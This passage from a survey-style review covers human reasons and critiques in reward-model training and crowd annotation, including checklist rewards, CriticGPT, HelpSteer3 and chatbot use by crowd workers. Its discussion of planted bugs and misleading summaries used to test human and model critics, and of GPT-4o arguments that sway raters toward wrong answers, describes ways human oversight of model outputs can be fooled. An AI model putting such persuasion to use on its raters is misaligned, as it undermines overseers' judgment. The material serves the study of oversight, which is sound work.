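Training rewards a model for listing the raters' points early. For each reason that matches a point on the raters' checklist, the score takes the share of reasons up to that position that match. It adds these shares and divides by the number of points on the checklist. Suppose the checklist has four points and the model gives three reasons. If its first and third reasons match, it scores (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match, it scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29. A wrong verdict scores zero, and so does a right verdict with no matching reason,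 which makes this much stricter than a bonus for matching reasons.

The trained model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of questions with verifiable answers. Training on verdicts alone produced scores about 3 points lower on RM-Bench and 7 points lower on JudgeBench. However, a later team gained little from the same idea.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, also use checklists, but train a separate model to write them, so that they can cover pairs for which no human critique exists. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated, and the critique scores

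2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number misstated. With two matched, one missing and one misstated, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the model had left out the misstated point instead, it would score 4/6, or 0.67, so saying something false costs more than saying nothing. When all of the model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it sees the checklist and its gaps and tries again, without learning which answer the raters preferred.

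Li and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on the same two starting models, and averaged the results over seven tests:

| Training method | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Matching the raters' points (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*) | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonus for a similar critique (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*) | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
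| Checklists (*EnGRICH*) | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The similarity bonus made almost no difference here, which casts doubt on how far its earlier two-point gain carries over to other models and data. Matching the raters' points did only about as well as training on verdicts, but it used a fifth as many pairs because it requires human critiques. The critiques may have made up for the smaller number of pairs, or those 12,000 pairs may just have been better than the rest. Training a verdict-only model on the same 12,000 pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

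EnGRICH's gain of about three points is the strongest evidence so far that written reasons can improve a reward model. Li and colleagues also varied the number of pairs with human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 choices the same, and performance rose with the number of critiques. However, a much larger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the critiques into checklists and judged how well early attempts met them, while the verdict-only model was trained without this help. Some of the gain may therefore have come from Qwen3.7-Max's own judgment. The researchers could test this by having it write checklists without seeing any human critiques.

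### Letting a reason change the target

A reason can also affect training without any comparison of texts. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) train a simulated racing car from people's choices between short clips of driving. A person picks the better clip and indicates whether safety was the reason, for example because the car in the other clip drove onto the grass. People choose from fixed options, so nobody has to write or interpret free text.

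The reward model again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the target depends on the reason. If someone prefers the first clip only because the car gets further, the target might be 0.75. If they prefer it because the second clip is unsafe, the target is 1. The penalty becomes

−μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

where μ is the target and P is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. This penalty is smallest when P equals μ. For a target of 0.75, the ideal gap between the two clips' rewards is about 1.1, and training pushes the gap back down if it grows larger. For a target of 1, no gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. Unsafe driving therefore ends up with a much lower reward than slow driving, even if people reject both equally often.

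In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could make the car drive more safely or avoid the particular hazards a user cared about most. This sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

The same approach could work for language models. A developer might set a higher target when the rater's reason is a false claim than when it is clumsy formatting. This differs from asking raters how strong their preference is, because a rater may care more about formatting than the developer does. It would also make the stated reason matter much more than it does now. If a rater prefers an answer for its confident tone and then looks for an error in the other one to justify the choice, the developer would train the model as if a matter of taste were a serious factual error.

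## Written critiques of language-model answers

When annotators critique an answer, the text is the main product, and a score may be secondary or missing. This differs from justifying a preference, where the text supports the rater's choice. Developers collect critiques to train models that find faults in answers or revise them.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user typed only "Tourism marriage". The answer took this to mean a destination wedding, and listed eight aspects of such weddings and ten popular places. One annotator rated it "mostly helpful", the second-highest of five ratings, and wrote that some of it was generic, such as a whole point about "unique experiences". An editor deleted that point and left the rest alone. The rating alone would have shown only that the answer could be better, not what to change.

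Two other annotators wrote less useful critiques of the same answer, which shows that asking for a critique does not guarantee criticism. One also rated the answer "mostly helpful" but named no fault, and the other called it perfect.

### What the critics had to write

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had OpenAI's contractors critique summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors rated each summary from 1 to 7 and had to name at least one fault unless they gave it a 7. Each critique had to be specific and cover a single fault, and contractors marked how serious the fault was. For example, one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The dataset has 17,221 critiques of these single-aspect summaries and 21,726 critiques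 of other summaries and of answers to questions.

The HelpSteer3 annotators wrote two to ten sentences about each answer, starting with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could check facts online but could not use a language model. Three to five people critiqued each answer. After filtering, the dataset has three critiques for each of 81,642 answers, about 245,000 in total. Other annotators then edited some of the answers to fix the faults, and 14,461 edited answers remain in the data.

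*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares human critiques of computer code with those of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. Some contractors inserted a subtle bug into an answer and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. Others reviewed code without knowing where the bug was. They could run the code and consult manuals, did not have to score it, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. The length statistics for the training data imply about 7,300 human critiques, most of which seem to have been written by the people who inserted the bugs. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many came from people who had to find the bug themselves, and only those critiques show how good human critics are.

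### How accurate human critiques are

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their critics could find planted flaws. Some contractors wrote misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded what it was. Other contractors critiqued these summaries, taking as long as they needed, and found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. The contractors who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the critiques valid.

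The 27% probably understates how often people notice ordinary errors, since these flaws were meant to escape notice. The 73% is uncertain because the authors, though they knew the text well, were judging criticism of their own work with a particular flaw in mind, and may have dismissed other fair points.

Human code reviewers showed a similar pattern, catching far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT but also inventing far fewer problems. Contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing the source of each. They rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, missed anything serious, or included trivial or invented problems. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to short reviews, then to reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people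 could beat the models, but these reviewers were typical of the contractors who helped train ChatGPT.

Critiques written by humans are mostly right, but they leave a lot out. A critique that mentions no faults is therefore weak evidence that the answer has none.

HelpSteer3 relied on agreement between ratings rather than on planted faults. The researchers filtered the critiques by rating, much as they had filtered preferences for HelpSteer2. After reading some of the outlying critiques, they concluded that the critics who wrote them tended to be mistaken. The paper doesn't report how many critiques were removed, so the rate of disagreement is unknown. The filter would also keep critiques that contradict each other if their ratings matched.

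The editing stage provided another check on the critiques, because some editors ignored them and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In a sample of these disagreements, the researchers found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. This is encouraging, but the editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, which they would have had to fix.

People also disagree about which critiques are good. Saunders and colleagues' contractors agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, compared with 50% by chance. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about which of two code critiques was better overall, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to check the critiques against. Planting faults therefore makes critiques easier to judge as well as to score.

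### Whether writing a critique improves the rating

None of these projects compared people who wrote critiques with people who only rated the same answers, so their results cannot settle this question. Research on preference justifications lacks the same comparison.

The existing data give some reasons for doubt. People cannot account for a flaw in their rating if they miss it, and Saunders and colleagues' critics missed most of the planted flaws even though their only task was to find flaws. Requiring a critique for any rating below 7 also makes 7 the easiest rating to give. Critics found no flaws in 46% of model-written summaries, but the figure was only 22% for other critics who had suggestions to work from.

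Writing a critique may bias a person in its favor. In the CriticGPT study, contractors inserted a bug, described it, and then ranked their description alongside three model critiques. They typically rated their own description higher than independent raters did.

### Whether reading a critique improves the rating

Saunders and colleagues first gave people critiques to read while they chose between answers. Human-written critiques made their choices significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques produced a small gain that could have been due to chance. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five people who had read no critiques. If a critique revealed a fault that all five had missed, a reader who responded to it would have counted as wrong, so the real benefit may have been larger. The researchers dropped this experiment because it needed too much labeling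 to detect an effect.

In their main experiment, critics wrote their own critiques either unaided or after seeing up to eight from a model:

| | Unaided | With model critiques to read |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which critics found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |

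The ratings fell, but there was no gold rating to check whether the lower ones were more accurate. Readers found more of the planted flaws, which suggests that at least some of the drop was deserved. But the researchers say that some of the extra critiques were unimportant or nit-picky, and a reader who gives weight to trivial faults could rate an answer too low.

Results were less encouraging in a test with objectively correct answers. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed all the tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers think these critiques were little help because the critic could not find the bugs in such difficult code.

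They report a more positive result for answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, a second person who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. The researchers could have isolated the effect of reading the critiques by having some people review the same answers without them.

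### Training on critiques or on scores

Saunders and colleagues point out that an annotator's several minutes of reading usually produce only a single choice, and that a critique could teach a model much more. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) proposed a way to train on critiques. A person writes feedback on an answer, and the model uses it to write several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the feedback, and the model then trains on the chosen revisions.

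This only works if the model can follow the feedback. To test this, the researchers told models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), therefore used only the largest models for its main experiments.

In the HelpSteer3 work, Wang and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter model to imitate the human critiques and another to imitate the edits. They also trained an editor that never saw critiques. The scores below come from a GPT-4 model that compared each answer with a reference answer:

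| | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) | Arena Hard (hard prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without critiques | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with critiques | 64.4 | 86.4 |

The editor did better without critiques on easy prompts and better with them on hard ones. The researchers say this is because hard problems need more specific feedback, but the difference on hard prompts is 1.9 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5. Critiques and edits written by smaller models, with eight billion parameters, mostly made the answers worse.

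Neither editor was trained on scores, so the table does not compare critiques with scores. Another experiment comes closer to that comparison. When a reward model chose the best of 16 answers, the result on Arena Hard was 88.5. With about the same amount of computing, generating eight answers, using critiques to edit each one, and letting the same reward model choose the best gave 91.0. This suggests that using critiques with scores works better than using scores alone, but some of the gain may come from the human edits used to train the editor.

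In a more direct comparison using reward models, Li and colleagues trained two starting models to imitate the human critiques, separately from their checklist method. Imitation lowered one model's average score by 1.5 points and raised the other's by 2.1. Training on verdicts alone did better with both, although it used five times as many pairs. As with the HelpSteer2 justifications, training a model to copy what people wrote seems to be a poor way to learn from it.

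A better reward model is only useful if it leads to better answers. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same small language model with several reward models:

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with a bonus for critiques similar to a person's | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
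| Trained with checklists from human critiques | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

IFEval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The checklist version scored two to three points higher than the verdict-only version on each test, while the similarity bonus again made almost no difference. This is the best evidence that models trained with critiques improve more than models trained on choices alone. However, the gains are small, the table gives no margins of error, and the larger model that helped with the checklists may again account for some of the improvement.

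### Human and model critiques compared

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that human critiques were helpful much more often than their best model's. In 2024, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT produced naturally, and more than 80% of the time for bugs that contractors inserted.

The choice of bugs should have helped the human reviewers. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs, and contractors had to check that a model missed each inserted bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on inserted bugs, but ordinary ChatGPT also caught more of them than people did. Current models are far better at programming than either of these, so paying people to hunt for bugs unaided is probably an even worse use of money now.

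Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments, and their final critiques contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own.

Critiques of ordinary chat answers are harder to compare because the answers rarely have a known fault to find. HelpSteer3 trained a model on human critiques and compared it with a general-purpose model that critiqued its own answers. The general-purpose model's critiques were four to five times as long and often asked for more detail. When the same editor used both kinds, the trained model's critiques led to slightly better answers on hard prompts (85.4 against 84.6), but the difference was within the margin of error. On a test of medium difficulty, the general-purpose model's critiques did better.

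Other studies measure how closely a model's critique resembles a person's, and the results depend heavily on the measure. Li and colleagues report two measures for their larger checklist-trained model. When the model's verdict was right, its critique failed to match the person's main arguments in only 17% of cases. On the other measure, the average overlap between the model's points and the person's was about 19 out of 100. Both figures come from the same dataset and the same judge, GPT-5.5, so neither should be used alone to measure quality.

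Human critiques don't closely resemble each other. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares human and model critiques of the aesthetics of images. People wrote 54 words on average, while one model without a length limit wrote 281. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the model's critiques scored 0.62 against the human ones, while the human critiques scored 0.51 against each other. This may be because a long critique that touches on everything will probably resemble anyone's. On a measure of shared wording, the model's critiques scored 0.11, compared with 0.15 for the human ones. Neither measure shows whose critiques were better.

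Human critiques still seem useful for checking models' critiques. In Wang and colleagues' study of the similarity bonus, the weakest judge, GPT-4o mini, gained the most from having a human critique for comparison. It correctly judged 13 of 49 model critiques without one and 36 with one.

People can also explain what they wanted from an answer, which a model can only guess. Unlike the presence of a bug, whether "unique experiences" deserves its own point in an answer about weddings depends on the reader. The HelpSteer3 critics had not written the prompts, so they also had to guess what the users wanted. Critiques from the users themselves would be more informative about this, and a model could not replace them just by being better at finding errors.

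## Reasons written or suggested by a language model

Most uses of written reasons depend on the rater having written them. Researchers expected a required reason to discourage careless work because faking one would take effort, but a chatbot removes that effort. A worker can click a label at random, paste in the item and get a fluent justification within seconds. The chatbot will probably justify even a wrong label, since the models Zuo and colleagues tested could justify nearly every label on nearly every item.

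Some chatbot use is less harmful. A worker who uses a chatbot only to correct grammar has still made the judgment and supplied the reason. If the worker also uses the chatbot to choose the label, the label may well be right, but the project has paid for a person's judgment and received a chatbot's output instead.

### Early estimates

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words. To spot machine-written summaries, they trained a small classifier on 128 summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote when given the same instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of the examples held back from training.

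The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 61%) a more than even probability of being machine-written. It gave 15 of them (33%, with an interval of 20% to 45%) a probability of at least 98%. These intervals allow for the small sample but not for the classifier's mistakes. The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier labeled all five summaries typed without any pasting as human, which is reassuring, though five are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The task also made chatbot use tempting, because summarizing medical research is tedious and language models can do it easily.

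A follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the share at about a third on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site aimed at researchers. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, to see what would reduce it:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
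| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use language models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points. Combining an explicit request with either obstacle cut use by almost half, while asking people to use their own words had no clear effect. Strict signs, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, identified 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using a language model when asked afterwards.

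Telling workers not to use language models also led them to keep fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. Machine-written summaries kept more of these terms than human ones did (40% against 31%), so a project that pays bonuses for thorough reasons may reward people for using a chatbot.

### Recent measurements

Estimates from 2025 differ widely between platforms. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 people on Prolific, about 9% of whom submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two sites. They counted participants as suspected chatbot users if the participants admitted using one or if their copying and pasting suggested it, such as copying a question and pasting in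 outside text. This flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or running several accounts. Samples of 50 are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Many of the experiments on requiring reasons, including the search-relevance experiment, used Mechanical Turk before chatbots existed, and the same design might give quite different results there now.

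Automated detectors can also give high estimates of AI-generated text. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used language models as detectors and flagged about 31% of responses collected after 2022 as AI-generated. The detectors also flagged some responses from earlier studies, which the researchers treat as false alarms.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat histories rather than guessing from the text. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model then checked whether any conversation held during a task had helped to answer it. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of submissions, and this share did not rise detectably over the three years.

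That rate is much lower than in the summarization studies, but it covers all kinds of research tasks, many of which presumably needed no writing. Sehgal and colleagues do not report a rate for tasks with written answers, which an annotation project would need. They also had no histories from other chatbots, which 76.5% of these workers used at least monthly. About half of the assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or another fixed kind of answer, so some workers get labels as well as prose from a chatbot.

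Although assistance was rare, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% said they had ever used AI on one, or an estimated 14% when the method kept individual answers secret. These figures are hard to reconcile, because about 63% of people in the survey used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the total should be at least 43%. The survey figures could be too low because people may forget a single use. The 68% could also be too high, because the average worker had about 1,750 submissions on record and a single false match was enough to count someone as having used ChatGPT.

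The top 5% of workers, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In each version of the relevance experiment, about 33 workers did half the judging, so one or two heavy chatbot users in such a group could affect a large share of the labels.

### Bans and enforcement

There is little evidence about whether people who rate chatbot answers for a living use language models to do it. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts don't show how common the practice is.

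The documents tell reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead. Signs of AI use include repetitive wording and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy also makes it hard for wrongly accused contractors to defend themselves.

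Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Requiring a reason might once have exposed this, but a chatbot could now write a plausible defense of either choice.

Crowdsourcing sites leave much of the enforcement to researchers. Prolific offers an optional check for AI-written text, but according to Sehgal and colleagues it covers only open-ended questions. They also looked at AI-assisted submissions that researchers had already approved or rejected, and found 60 in which the worker's ChatGPT conversation included the study's ban on AI. The researchers had approved and paid for all 60.

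*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed workers using language models. Most of the 44 had expected it, and about 70% had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. After finding it, 57% excluded the affected responses and 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

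### Reasons shown to the rater

Some projects supply the reasons themselves, hoping to save raters time or point them to evidence they would miss. Ramírez and colleagues (2019) highlighted parts of a text before crowd workers classified it. Highlighting reduced the workers' effort but did not make them more accurate, and poor highlights made them less accurate.

*Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) tried ChatGPT's explanations on a harder problem, deciding whether an Instagram post was paid advertising. There were eleven volunteers, including four legal experts. Seven labeled 200 posts without help and eight labeled them with explanations; four people did both. A typical explanation listed key words, such as a brand's name, and cited a discount code as a sign of a partnership.

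Bertaglia and colleagues report relative increases of 15.65% in agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) and 3.45% in accuracy. The accuracy figure covers only posts that disclosed the advertising with a tag such as #ad, which the researchers had included to check that people were paying attention. Accuracy on these posts rose from 90.62% to 93.75%, which matches 29 and 30 correct out of 32, so the whole gain appears to be one post. The researchers had no gold labels for measuring accuracy on undisclosed advertising, which was the point of the study.

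When all raters read the same suggestion, their agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose five raters each label 80% of posts correctly, half the posts are advertisements, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.36. A majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If all five instead always follow a suggestion that is also right 80% of the time, kappa rises to 1 and the labels look far more reliable. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because they all make the same mistakes.

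Bertaglia's volunteers seem to have followed the suggestions to some extent. The explanations did not state ChatGPT's label, but they often implied it. Among the four volunteers who labeled posts both with and without explanations, the majority label matched ChatGPT's on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87% with them. The researchers had told ChatGPT to favor "sponsored" when in doubt, to catch more hidden advertising. With explanations, the share of posts labeled sponsored rose from 55% to 60%. Some of the extra labels may be correct, but the volunteers could also have picked up the bias that this instruction gave ChatGPT.

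Seven of the eight people who saw explanations said they felt more confident. All eight found the highlighted words helpful, but only three found the reasoning helpful. If the highlighted words provide most of the benefit, a project could show them without the reasoning, which would make ChatGPT's opinion less obvious.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how people judge answers when the argument they read may favor the wrong one. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about social situations and everyday common sense, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People on Prolific then read one or both arguments and rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer in each condition, giving 3,000 ratings.

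| Argument shown | Social: correct answers | Social: wrong answers | Common sense: correct answers | Common sense: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favor made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read a defense of something obvious start to wonder why it needs one. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may account for some of the drop for correct answers. The comparison between arguments for and against avoids that problem and shows a shift of 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the kind of answer.

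Every kind of argument also made it harder for raters to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For the social questions, the gap between correct and wrong answers was 1.77 points with no argument and about one point or less with any kind of argument. Showing both sides did not restore the gap. These questions were about ordinary life, on which people need little help, so the arguments were more likely to confuse raters than to inform them. An argument that points to a fact the rater can check, such as a bug in a program, may do better.

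### Machine-written reasons for preference training

If a developer only needs reasons to train a model, people may not have to write them. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024), Just and colleagues took existing datasets of people's choices between two answers, had a language model explain why the chosen answer was better, and trained another model on both the choices and the explanations. Training penalized the model for failing to favor the chosen answer and, with an adjustable weight, for failing to predict the explanation. They report that the explanations let the model learn more from the same number of choices.

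As with the program-chosen highlights for film reviews, this weakens the case for paying people to supply reasons, since generated text costs very little.

However, a generated explanation contains no information about what the rater noticed. The model is given the rater's choice and generates a justification for it, even if the rater misclicked or believed a false claim. Human critiques seem to add something, judging by Li and colleagues' results with checklists. A sensible compromise would be to pay people to write reasons for a few thousand pairs, make sure they write them themselves, and generate the rest. Nobody appears to have compared human reasons, machine reasons and extra choices at equal cost.

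This comparison is more urgent because some raters paste in reasons written by a chatbot. A developer that pays for human reasons and receives these instead has bought text it could have generated itself for almost nothing, and may credit people with any benefit the text brings.

### Checking who wrote a reason

A copied excerpt is the easiest reason to check, because a program can confirm that it appears in the item. This check would have caught the 11.5% of passages in the 2018 relevance study that came from the wrong document. It would also detect the use of a chatbot, but only if the chatbot misquoted the item. An accurate excerpt from a chatbot would still be useful, since a reviewer can judge whether it supports the label without knowing who found it.

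Chatbots would be a bigger problem for McDonnell and colleagues' method of discarding labels with unusual passages, because workers who use the same chatbot will probably paste the same passages, whether or not they are right. Machine-written text is more uniform than human text. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot answers had an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the other answers.

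Recorded keystrokes are stronger evidence about free text. Someone who submits 80 words after pressing twelve keys did not type them. But a worker can read a chatbot's answer on another screen and retype it, and Xu and Malkin acknowledge they would miss this. They doubt that many people do it, since retyping saves little time. That may be true of a short survey answer, but someone who struggles to think of a reason might still find it easier to retype one.

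It is better to record pasting than to disable it. When Xu and Malkin disabled paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the script. Disabling paste would also stop workers from pasting an excerpt, though they could highlight it on the page instead.

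Working time is a weak clue to AI use. Many researchers treat very fast work as a sign of it, and in the published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, people who admitted using a language model took 22% less time. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference was not significant. A worker can also leave the page open while doing something else, so a long visit does not prove that they read it.

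Counting how often people left the survey's browser tab worked little better. It identified suspected chatbot users with 79.9% accuracy, but only 46 of the 199 people were suspects, so assuming that nobody had used a chatbot would have been right 77% of the time.

Xu and Malkin also asked an ordinary reading-comprehension question that chatbots answer easily. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of the other participants. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. Annotators who did this would submit good reasons with bad labels. But 41 of the 46 suspects were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other participants were on Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms more than chatbot use. In the larger keystroke study on Prolific, people with outsourced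 answers did better than the rest, by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

None of these studies tested spoken reasons. Recording them would stop a worker from pasting text, and hesitations or changes of mind might reveal something about how the worker judged the item. But a worker can read a chatbot's answer aloud, and software can imitate a voice. A live follow-up question, such as which sentence on the page would have changed the worker's mind, would be harder to prepare for. Live questions would also cost far more than a text box, so a project could probably afford them only for a sample of judgments or for the few workers who do most of the labeling.
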